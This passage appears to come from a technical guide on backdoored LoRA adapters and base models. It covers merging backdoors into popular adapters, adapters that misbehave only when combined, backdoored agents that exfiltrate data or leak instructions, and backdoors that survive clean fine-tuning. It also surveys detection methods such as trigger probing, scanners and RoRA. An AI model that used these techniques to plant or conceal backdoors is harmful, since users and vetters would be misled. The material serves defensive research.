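| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B, medicine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B, coding | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

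Liu and colleagues combined several triggers in different ways on the two models, so the rows for Llama and Mistral aren't strictly comparable.

The first row slightly understates how well most of the merged adapters performed. The task adapters came in five kinds, which differed in the matrices they changed. After merging, four of the five scored about 87%, almost the same as the average for task adapters alone. The fifth kind, which changes only the query and key matrices, scored 76% and lowered the average. That layout is uncommon on Hugging Face, where it was not among the four most frequent for any of the popular base models that Liu and colleagues surveyed.

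Coding scores fell much more, by a fifth on Llama and by more than two fifths on Mistral. Someone who knew how well the original coding adapter performed would probably notice the loss, but a user might have tried only the merged adapter.

These results came from merges in which the backdoor and the task mostly occupied different matrices. When both changed the same matrices of Llama, attack success on the common-sense adapters averaged only 55.3%, although the task score was about the same at 85.9%. A little algebra helps to explain the difference. If two adapters change the same matrix W, the output for an input h is

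Wh + ΔW₁h + ΔW₂h

Whoever trained the backdoor, ΔW₁, did so without the task update ΔW₂. The extra term ΔW₂h therefore shifts the output away from what the backdoor needs, in a direction that nobody planned for. Some merging methods make this worse, because they add the two A matrices together and the two B matrices together before multiplying:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. If the adapters change different matrices, neither problem arises within a matrix, since each matrix receives only the update trained for it. The two functions still affect each other indirectly, because every layer works on the vectors that earlier layers produced. The backdoor therefore changes the inputs to the task's matrices, and vice versa. The coding scores show that using separate matrices limits this interference but doesn't remove it.

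It also helps if the two functions naturally depend on different parts of the model. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested a backdoored maths adapter by deleting the updates to one type of matrix at a time. The backdoor, which inserted a company's name, worked just as well without the query updates. Deleting the feed-forward updates cut its success rate from 92.5% to 35%, but the maths score was 30.5%, about the same as the clean adapter's. Evidently, the maths ability didn't need the feed-forward updates, but the backdoor mostly did. Lelle's work also suggests that the backdoor is mainly in the feed-forward matrices. In 2025, Liu and colleagues deleted the feed-forward updates from an adapter that contained only a backdoor, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

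Merging does not always carry a backdoor over so well. Chen and colleagues compared their own method with a simple merge, which added the weights of a poisoned adapter to those of their four public ones. After the simple merge, the backdoor worked between 21% and 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for planted behaviours they didn't test. Still, an attacker can merge one backdoor into hundreds of adapters with almost no effort, so not every copy needs to work.

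A user can sometimes detect this kind of copying by comparing a little-known adapter, matrix by matrix, with popular adapters for the same task and base model. If the person who merged the adapters left the task's matrices unchanged, they will be identical to those in the original adapter. A file that shares half its matrices with a well-known adapter and differs in the rest needs an explanation. Finding no match does not rule out copying, since rescaling the weights or training them a little further would change every number.

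### Adapters for image models

People who generate images often load several adapters at once, perhaps one for a character and another for a drawing style, so image models are useful for studying how a backdoor behaves when its adapter is used alongside others. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model that turns a text prompt into a picture. Their method, MasqLoRA, produces an adapter that draws cars as expected. But when the prompt puts a certain everyday adjective before "car", the model draws a cat, a dog or an aeroplane instead, depending on the version. Over thousands of images, this worked 99.8% of the time on the older version and 99.6% on the newer one.

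When Lyu and colleagues used ordinary data poisoning, mixing poisoned pictures into the training data, the backdoor worked only about 5% of the time, even though 30% of the examples were poisoned. They attribute this to the similarity between the clean and triggered prompts. The model treats "car" almost the same with or without an added adjective, so the clean and poisoned examples push the same small update in opposite directions. In the toy formula, this corresponds to a trigger that the model can hardly distinguish from the rest of the input. Lelle's trigger, a technical citation, was far more distinctive, and a few dozen examples were enough.

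MasqLoRA overcame the problem by changing the training objective, which only the person who trains the adapter can do. A dishonest publisher can therefore build a backdoor that responds to such an ordinary phrase, but an honest publisher with a poisoned dataset is less likely to end up with one, at least on this evidence from one type of model. Users will also type everyday triggers by chance and see the result, which could expose the backdoor.

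Lyu and colleagues then loaded several of their adapters together. Attack success for the car adapters fell slowly, from 99.8% with one to 96.8% with two, 94.5% with three and 91.6% with four. For the artistic style adapters, which they had backdoored to produce disturbing images, it fell from 81.4% with one to 65.5% with four. Ordinary pictures also matched their prompts less well, with scores on a standard measure falling from 31.2 to 27.3 for the car adapters and from 30.6 to 23.4 for the style adapters.

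All the adapters in these stacks came from the same attack, so the test doesn't quite match the usual case of one bad adapter among several clean ones. It does show that a backdoor can survive considerable interference. A user can't rely on a second or third adapter to disable a backdoor in the first, and the extra adapters may degrade the images before they stop the attack.

### Adapters that misbehave only together

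A backdoor can be split across adapters. In *LoRango* (2026), two image adapters each looked harmless alone, producing the planted behaviour in 2.8–4.6% of images. When a user loaded both, it appeared in 97.9–98.7% of images, with no trigger in the prompt. The paper also cites Ding (2026), in which language-model adapters that seem harmless separately make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests when combined.

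Testing each adapter separately can't rule this out. The vetting has to cover the exact combination that will run, with the same base model, the same adapter files and the same strength setting for each adapter. A test of two adapters at full strength doesn't show how they behave when one runs at half strength, because changing the strength changes the sum the model computes.

The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all. Ten adapters form 45 pairs and 1,013 sets of two or more. It is more practical to choose the few sets people need, test those and configure the software to refuse any others. Each approved set needs a record of its files' hashes and strength settings. Adding an adapter, replacing one with a newer version or changing a setting creates a new combination that needs its own test.

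## Why training an adapter does not clean a compromised base model

If a base model contains a backdoor, training a clean adapter for it will usually leave the backdoor working. A company that doesn't trust other people's adapters can train its own on data it has checked and still end up with a model that does its task well but responds to the trigger, even though nothing in the adapter file is wrong.

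### How much of a backdoor survives clean training

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, planted backdoors in Llama and in BERT and RoBERTa, two older, smaller models often used to classify text. They planted the backdoors with one collection of film reviews and did the user's clean training with another, to imitate an attacker who knows the user's task but doesn't have the user's data. On Llama, a backdoor triggered by a sentence worked 14% of the time after full fine-tuning and every time after LoRA training or prompt tuning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, tested newer models (Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen 2.5) and found that backdoors triggered by a word or sentence still worked between 83% and 99.9% of the time after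 clean LoRA training.

Full fine-tuning removes backdoors less reliably than the 14% suggests. When Zhao, Gan and colleagues planted the same Llama backdoor using the user's own dataset, it worked 99.7% of the time after full fine-tuning. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents, models that act for a user through tools such as a web browser. A backdoor made these agents send the user's data to an outsider. After full fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer-service tasks and every time in web browsing. The clean browsing examples came from the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed.

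*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in three coding agents. Their backdoors worked every time at first, but only 7%, 8% and 20% of the time after 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. More intensive training may explain part of the difference. In the customer-service tests, Boisvert and colleagues trained for about 300 steps at most, and their learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was a fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues'. But the backdoor also survived Boisvert and colleagues' browsing runs, which used higher learning rates.

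Training for longer on the same data hardly helped. In the agent where the backdoor still worked 20% of the time, another 3,100 steps lowered the rate only to 17%. From about that point, 800 more steps on the same data left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 steps on new data lowered it to 2%. The novelty of the data may not be the only reason for the larger drop, because the new examples were failed attempts at coding tasks and the run that used them was longer. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects further training can prepare the backdoor to survive more of it.

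Accuracy on the user's task does not reveal a surviving backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked a model's confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor working

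The usual explanation is that LoRA trains too few parameters to overwrite a backdoor. Zhao, Gan and colleagues take this view, and some of their evidence fits it. They compared two versions of P-tuning, a relative of prompt tuning, on RoBERTa. Backdoors worked 90% of the time on average after tuning with the version that trains fewer parameters, and 59% after tuning with the one that trains more.

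*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) argues that the main problem is the strength of the update and the directions it acts along. The email sorter's toy formula, score = e + u·t, helps show why. Suppose the base model already has u = −4.5. Clean emails never mention the hotel chain, so training on them can't change u. (In a real model, the same weights handle the trigger and ordinary words, so full fine-tuning can disturb the backdoor by accident.) But clean training can raise e, the evidence of urgency. An urgent email with e = 3 scores −1.5 when it mentions the chain. If training raises e to 5, the score becomes 0.5 and the sorter answers "urgent" again, because the evidence of urgency now outweighs the backdoor, which is still there.

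Luong and Chen work out how strong an update has to be for this to happen. They write the adapted matrix as W′ = W + sΔW. Here ΔW is the plain product BA, and the scaling factor s = α/r stays separate. They consider a linear classifier, in which W turns an input vector of length 1 directly into one score per label. The backdoor fails on a triggered input if the correct label scores higher than the attacker's label. Whether it does depends on these quantities:

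- σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW, the most that each matrix can stretch any input.
- ρ_bd measures how hard W pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of the hardest push possible for a matrix with largest singular value σ_pre.
- ρ_cl measures how hard ΔW pushes the same input, without the trigger, towards the correct label, as a fraction of the hardest push possible with σ_Δ.
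- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change ΔW's push, on the same scale as ρ_cl.
- ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr is the part of ΔW's helpful push that remains in the worst case.

If ρ_eff is above zero, the correct label wins whenever s is greater than

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

In the proof, W pushes the output on a triggered input toward the attacker's label by at most ρ_bd·σ_pre, and the scaled update pushes it toward the correct label by at least s·ρ_eff·σ_Δ. (Both bounds omit a shared factor of √2, which cancels.) The update's push is larger when s exceeds s*. Luong and Chen state the assumption about ρ_bd as a minimum push, but their proof works only if it is a maximum, which is how it is used here.

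Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ρ_bd = 0.3, ρ_cl = 0.5, ρ_tr = 0.2, σ_pre = 20 and σ_Δ = 1. Then ρ_eff is 0.3, W pushes towards the attacker's label with a strength of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the update pushes back with a strength of 0.3 for each unit of s, so s* = 6/0.3 = 20. The usual α/r is about 1 or 2, and at s = 2 the update's push is only 0.6. Making the update five times as strong (σ_Δ = 5) would lower s* to 4. If ρ_tr were as large as ρ_cl, the formula would not guarantee success at any scale.

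The threshold is a worst-case guarantee, so a backdoor may also fail when s is below s*.

### How well the experiments support the explanation

In BERT and RoBERTa, Luong and Chen found that the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far smaller than that of the base matrix across the layers. They also increased the scaling factor s of a LoRA adapter that had already been trained on a backdoored Llama. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first, then fell sharply once s was large enough. This supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't check the formula's value for it, which would require measuring ρ_bd, ρ_cl and ρ_tr. Scaling alone is a poor remedy because at s = 128 the model also made more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

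Luong and Chen also suggest that ρ_cl is small because the poisoned base models can already do much of the task, which leaves LoRA little to learn. This fits the poisoned Llama less well than the poisoned BERT. Before any fine-tuning, BERT classified 86% of product reviews correctly, but Llama got only 51% of film reviews right, about the same as guessing between the two labels. LoRA raised Llama's accuracy to 96%, so there was plenty to learn, and the backdoor still worked every time.

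The proof also can't show that low rank is harmless. Its matrix has one row per label, and all of Luong and Chen's tasks have two labels, so no update to the matrix can have a rank above 2. Limiting the rank to 8 or 16 therefore doesn't exclude any updates. The limit does restrict updates to the large matrices inside a transformer, but the proof doesn't cover those. Luong and Chen's modified form of LoRA suppressed most of the backdoors without using a higher rank, which is better evidence that low rank isn't the main problem.

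### RoRA, a modified form of LoRA

Luong and Chen's method, RoRA (regularized low-rank adaptation), changes LoRA in three ways. The first is dropout, which temporarily switches off a random tenth of the base weights at each training step. The task then depends more on the update, which should raise ρ_cl.

RoRA also penalises the update for acting along the base matrix's singular directions, some of which may belong to the backdoor. This should lower ρ_tr. (The singular directions of a large matrix can fill the whole space. The penalty then has to single out some of them, or it would only shrink the update.)

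After training, RoRA multiplies the update by σ_pre/σ_Δ, so that the update's largest singular value matches the base matrix's. Luong and Chen do this only in the top three layers, which have the most influence on the choice of label. In the example above, the multiplier would be 20, equal to the threshold s*. If the first two changes had raised ρ_cl to 0.6 and lowered ρ_tr to 0.1, s* would fall to 12, well below the multiplier.

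The table shows how often the backdoors worked after each kind of clean training.

| Model and trigger | Film reviews, full | Film reviews, LoRA | Film reviews, RoRA | Product reviews, full | Product reviews, LoRA | Product reviews, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 84.2% | 1.5% |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
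| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama, word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| Llama, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% | 90.2% | 100% | 10.2% |

RoRA's clean accuracy was at most 2.2 points below LoRA's on these tasks, and each training step took at most 17% longer. The comparison somewhat favours RoRA, because its figures are the best of several runs, while the others come from Zhao, Gan and colleagues.

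RoRA did worse on a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Backdoors with a sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. Those with a word trigger worked 5% of the time on BERT, 6% on RoBERTa and 30% on Llama. After full fine-tuning on this task, every backdoor still worked at least 98% of the time, even though the attacker had planted them using film reviews. Training on a different task from the attacker's therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor will be removed.

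Most of the defense's effect seems to come from dropout. On the film reviews, dropout alone lowered the success rate of Llama's sentence backdoor from 100% to 13%, while the penalty alone left it at 98%. But the result depends heavily on the amount of dropout. With half the usual amount, Llama's word backdoor worked 54% of the time, and with three times as much, clean accuracy fell to 89% and attack success rose sharply. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they can't tell whether the chosen setting worked.

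Raising α before training doesn't replace rescaling afterwards. When Luong and Chen trained RoRA on RoBERTa with α = 128 and rank 8, the word-triggered backdoor still worked 69% of the time. RoRA also helped less when combined with some LoRA variants. With DoRA on Llama, the sentence-triggered backdoor still worked 75% of the time on film reviews and 89% on product reviews.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues offer another remedy. They fully fine-tune a small, clean model on the user's task, then train the adapter to make the large model imitate it. After this training, word backdoors worked 2–7% of the time on the three newer models. The user needs a small model that they already trust and that is good enough at the task to teach the large one.

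### Using an adapter to test the base model

An adapter can also serve as a measuring instrument. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, freeze a classifier that may contain a backdoor and train a separate small adapter towards each of its classes. They expect the attacker's target class to need less change than the others, because the model already has a shortcut to it. For each class they measure the size of the update relative to the base matrix and its alignment with that matrix:

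E = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ and C = ⟨W, ΔW⟩/(‖W‖‖ΔW‖)

C is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. Arazzi and Nocera convert E and C into z-scores, which measure how far each class is from the median class relative to the typical spread. The suspicion score is z_C − z_E, so a class scores high if its update is both unusually well aligned and unusually small.

They run the test twice for each class, once with a small set of clean examples and once with inputs generated from the model. If both runs point to the same class, they treat that class as the target. If not, they keep a short list of suspected classes.

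Arazzi and Nocera tried this on image classifiers of four designs. When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, the test ranked the target class first 86.7% of the time and in the top three 94.3% of the time. The best of three existing methods ranked it first 80.0% of the time. Using a low rank reduced the compute the test needed but did not make it more accurate. In a separate comparison, the test identified the right class 96% of the time at rank 8 and every time at rank 64.

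The test is much weaker against subtle attacks. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, the list of suspects included the target just 42% of the time. The test also did poorly when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, as in the text backdoors that Luong and Chen studied. With these correctly labeled examples, both runs identified the wrong class on three of the four designs.

False alarms are also common. The test flagged 12 of 48 clean models, including 42% of the clean models with only ten classes. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about 25 of every 26 alarms would be false.

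Arazzi and Nocera did not test language models, and the method doesn't transfer to them easily. A chatbot has no short list of classes to compare. A two-label text classifier does, but two values are always equally far from their median, so the z-scores are the same whether or not there is a backdoor.

Zhao, Gan and colleagues built a test for text classifiers that relies on backdoors surviving light training. They give the user's clean examples random labels and train a small set of added weights on them. The resulting model has low confidence on ordinary inputs but very high confidence when a trigger is present. A filter then rejects any input that this model classifies with more than 70% confidence. With the filter, word and sentence backdoors in a LoRA-trained Llama never worked, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. A backdoor triggered by a grammatical pattern still worked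 29% of the time. The filter protects a model in use, but it can't clear a base model in advance, because it reacts only when a triggered input arrives.

### What to do about the base model before vetting adapters

Choosing a base model first makes sense because an adapter works properly only with the model it was trained for. The safest choice is the original release from a maker with a reputation to lose, since a matching hash can't rule out a backdoor already in the release. A user who needs a compressed version can make one from the original files.

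The next step is to test the base model alone, including with the trigger-search tools used on adapters, and to save every prompt and answer. If the adapted model later does something odd, the user can check whether the base model does it too. Without that record, a user might blame a clean adapter for a fault in the base, or keep replacing adapters while the backdoor stays in place. A base model that can't do the task may not show a backdoor until an adapter teaches it the task, so the user has to repeat the tests with the adapter attached.

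For a high-stakes use, a user with clean training data can train an adapter on each of two base models from unrelated developers and examine the inputs on which the adapted models disagree. The two base models are unlikely to share a backdoor unless both developers trained on the same poisoned data. The comparison can expose a backdoor only if a trigger appears in the inputs, so it is more useful as an ongoing check on real traffic than as a one-time test.

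If there is good reason to suspect the base model, the best course is to replace it. Full fine-tuning on fresh data or RoRA may weaken the backdoor, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that either has worked.

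## Testing an adapter by running it

After choosing a base model and recording its answers, the user can attach the adapter and try behavioural probing, which means running the adapted model on chosen inputs and looking for answers that a clean adapter would not give. This works even when someone has merged the adapter into its base, and it doesn't require the training data. However, it reveals a backdoor only if the inputs contain the trigger or something close to it.

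### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Benchmark questions resemble what ordinary users ask, but an attacker usually wants a trigger that ordinary users seldom type. If a trigger phrase occurs in one text in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it does, the trigger causes a single wrong answer, which lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point.

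Guessing the trigger is impractical if the guess has to be exact. A Qwen 2.5 model has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). Rounding down to 150,000 tokens gives 150,000², or 22.5 billion, two-token phrases. Trying a thousand phrases a second, with one prompt each, would take about 260 days. Trying every three-token phrase would take more than 100,000 years, and the trigger in Lelle's main experiments had eight tokens.

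Many backdoors don't need the exact trigger phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a very small Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference and that other words could also activate the backdoor. If one token is enough, the computer described above could try all 150,000 tokens on ten inputs each in 25 minutes.

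Searching through single tokens fails when the attacker uses a more complicated trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together. The search would also miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

### What a backdoor responds to

Lelle's study of the prompt-injection filter shows how hard it is to guess what will activate a backdoor, even for someone who knows the trigger. The trigger was a citation of a technical standard placed before the message. Lelle wrote 42 openings in ten categories, put each one in front of the injections in the test set, and counted how often the adapter labeled the combined text harmless. The table gives the average for each category. The Llama column covers the two Llama 3.2 1B adapters in which the backdoor worked well.

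| Opening | Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned examples | Qwen 1.5B, 50 poisoned examples | Llama 1B, 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 100% | 97%, 90% |
| Trigger with altered capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 100% | 74%, 69% |
| Other standards in the same series, with a section number | 92% | 96% | 26%, 21% |
| Same series, no section number | 81% | 90% | 27%, 22% |
| Section number alone | 3% | 5% | 27%, 23% |
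| Other bodies' standards, with a section number | 20% | 17% | 48%, 43% |
| Other bodies' standards, no section number | 16% | 18% | 59%, 54% |
| Laws and regulations | 3% | 5% | 48%, 45% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 3% | 22%, 19% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 1% | 8%, 1% |

A Qwen adapter trained on clean data scored 0% in every category.

Lelle had expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any authority followed by a section number, because that seemed easier to fit into a low-rank update than an exact phrase. The Qwen results contradict this. Leaving out the section number made little difference, but citing another body's standard did, so the model had instead learned to respond to the name of the series, which is essentially one token. A tester who tried only a few other standards could easily miss the backdoor. One citation from the right series, with any section number,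 would expose it.

Llama had instead learned to respond to the first word of the phrase, so it responded more often to other bodies' standards than to the trigger's own series. Even Lelle's control phrases, made of random rare words, had some effect, because one of them began with the same token. The trigger in capitals worked only 5–8% of the time. Lelle can't explain why the two models relied on different tokens, so a tester can't predict which token will matter and needs probes for many possible ones.

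### Two scores for a set of probes

Lelle turns the results of a probe set into two scores. Let r be the attack success rate with one opening, here the share of injections that the adapter calls harmless when that opening comes first. Then:

mean_attack_rate = average r over all openings

outlier_gap = highest r − average r

Suppose a set has 20 openings. If one works every time and the others never do, the average is 5% and the gap is 95 percentage points. If ten work every time and the others never do, the average is 50% and the gap is 50 points. If all 20 work every time, the gap is zero and only the average reveals the backdoor. The gap is therefore useful for detecting narrow backdoors, and the average for broad ones. In one of Lelle's adapters with 20 poisoned examples, the best opening worked 53% of the time and the average was 9%, for a gap of 44 points.

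Lelle computed both scores for 4 clean adapters and 30 trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples each. The probe set had 21 openings, including the trigger and five other citations from the same series. Both scores had an AUC of 1.000, meaning every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one. Removing the trigger from the set made no difference, because the five related citations still activated the backdoor.

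When Lelle removed those as well, the AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the average. With thresholds that flagged none of the clean adapters, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned ones (83%) and the average caught 26 (87%). The missed adapters had all been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work reliably. The stronger backdoors were detectable mainly because they responded weakly to other bodies' standards.

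Lelle's second trigger, a longer phrase made of common words, produced no such side effect. In one adapter, the phrase worked 82% of the time, and 78% after Lelle replaced one of its words. But no unrelated category of openings worked more than 3% of the time in any of the three poisoned adapters. Without related probes, their gaps were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and a clean adapter's was 2.9, so outlier_gap did not separate the poisoned adapters from the clean one. The average did slightly better, at 0.8%, 1.4% and 1.9% for the poisoned adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. But these differences amount to a handful of answers, and there was only one clean adapter for comparison.

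The threshold for outlier_gap was 2.5 points when the set included related citations. Lelle found that it also correctly classified seven adapters for Qwen 7B and four for Llama, and regards this as the study's strongest result. But the clean adapter in the second-trigger experiment had a gap of 3.1 points on the full probe set, which would have been a false alarm. That set had 45 openings instead of 21, and the highest of 45 rates tends by chance to be higher than the highest of 21. With 60 injections in the test, one changed answer moves an opening's rate by 1.7 points, so a little noise can push a gap past 2.5.

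### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give any image a chosen label, and repeats the search for every label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that change probably resembles the trigger.

This works well with images because a program can adjust pixels in tiny steps, but it can't adjust tokens that way. A chatbot also has no short list of labels to search. Khilar cites a public competition on finding triggers in language models, where gradient-based search reached a recall of only about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences.

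An adapter that sorts messages does have a short list of labels, and Lelle tried a simplified Neural Cleanse on the injection filter. The search started from 64 random six-token openings and swapped tokens to make the filter more likely to label injections "harmless". The method perfectly separated three clean adapters from three with 15 poisoned examples each. The search probably didn't find the trigger itself, because it covered so little of the vocabulary. The poisoned adapters were probably just easier to push towards "harmless" in general. Six adapters are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere.

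Lelle also tried STRIP, another method from 2019, which adds random text to a triggered input and treats a steady answer as a sign of a backdoor. Among the same six adapters, the clean ones gave steadier answers, so STRIP ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Anyone who borrows a detector from another kind of model should first test it on adapters they have poisoned themselves.

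Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. They noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and will repeat them when prompted in the right way. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and many of the outputs resemble training examples.
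2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few general prompts, and scores the effect. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

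L = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(log-likelihood of the usual answer)

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, which is low for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second term, entropy, measures how unpredictable the output is, and is close to zero when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer less likely. A real trigger should therefore score low on all three.

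In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered and flagged none of 13 clean models. Among the fixed-sentence models, it caught 20 of the 24 trained with LoRA or QLoRA and 16 of the 17 fully fine-tuned ones. Some of the phrases it reconstructed barely resembled the trigger but still activated the backdoor every time. BAIT, a 2025 method that reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, did less well on the same families of models and did not finish within 24 hours on one of them.

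Vetting a stranger's adapter is likely to be harder than these tests. Half of the examples used to train the fixed-sentence backdoors were poisoned, about 1,300. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples, or 4% of the training set, and a model may not memorise so few well enough to repeat them. All 41 models also had the same trigger and the same reply. The six that wrote insecure code were fully fine-tuned, so the study has no results for adapters with open-ended harmful behaviour. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

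An outside test supports the doubt about memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to produce a villain's quote when a user wrote obsessively about a certain series of novels, but not when the user merely mentioned them. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Using the scanner's approach, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples. This may be because the share of poisoned data was small or because the trigger was not a fixed phrase.

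The scanner also needs a suitable measure of changed behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and weighted the score differently for the two. An adapter that always answers "urgent" or "routine" gives predictable output with or without a trigger, so the entropy term would help little. A tester would instead have to measure how often the label changes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends it as one part of a broader defence.

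Triggers based on meaning remain harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for them with tools that examine a model's internals, assuming that the tester already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. The tester can check any suggested trigger by adding it to some inputs and running the model.

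### A limit on what querying can find

Some backdoors can't be found with any practical number of queries. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add such a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures. The altered classifier gives the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. Someone who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

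A person who can read the altered program might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. This result applies to particular learning methods based on random features, and the attacker has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

So no set of queries can prove that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. Testing may still be useful against ordinary poisoned adapters, because the theorem shows only that an attacker can construct an undetectable backdoor. That construction relies on a signature check, which training on mislabelled examples doesn't insert.

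*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason. If an attacker can teach a model a trigger rule just by labelling examples, then a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers. In one experiment, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. Four models of 7–9 billion parameters learned to distinguish lists with the trigger from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85–93%. In the other experiment, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

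The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone vetting a stranger's adapter doesn't have. It also doesn't cover a publisher who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights. For an adapter trained on an ordinary poisoned dataset, the main obstacle is finding inputs that activate the backdoor, and a good set of probes makes finding them more likely.

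### How to test an adapter

The tester should run the exact combination that will go into use, with random sampling switched off so that repeated runs are comparable. The best starting point is a set of inputs for which someone would profit from a wrong answer, such as urgent emails for the email sorter or injections for the filter. The tester then adds possible triggers to these inputs:

- names and terms from the adapter's field, including companies, people, products, standards, dates and codes. A hundred different names are worth more than a hundred variations on one, because the model may have learned a single token;
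- many different first words, both common and rare, in lower case and in capitals;
- every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, if the adapter's answers are short enough to make this cheap;
- versions of the whole input in other styles, languages and sentence structures, or on other topics;
- combinations of these, spread over several messages if the adapter is for a chatbot.

Most of the additions can go at the start, but some should go in the middle and at the end, because Lelle's probes were all at the start and another backdoor may depend on position.

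It is best to compare each probe with others of similar length as well as with the unaltered input. Lelle's clean adapter missed 5 of the 60 injections when they stood alone but only 1 when the trigger phrase came first. The added text apparently made the filter slightly more likely to flag a message, an effect that could hide a weak backdoor if the probes were compared only with the plain messages.

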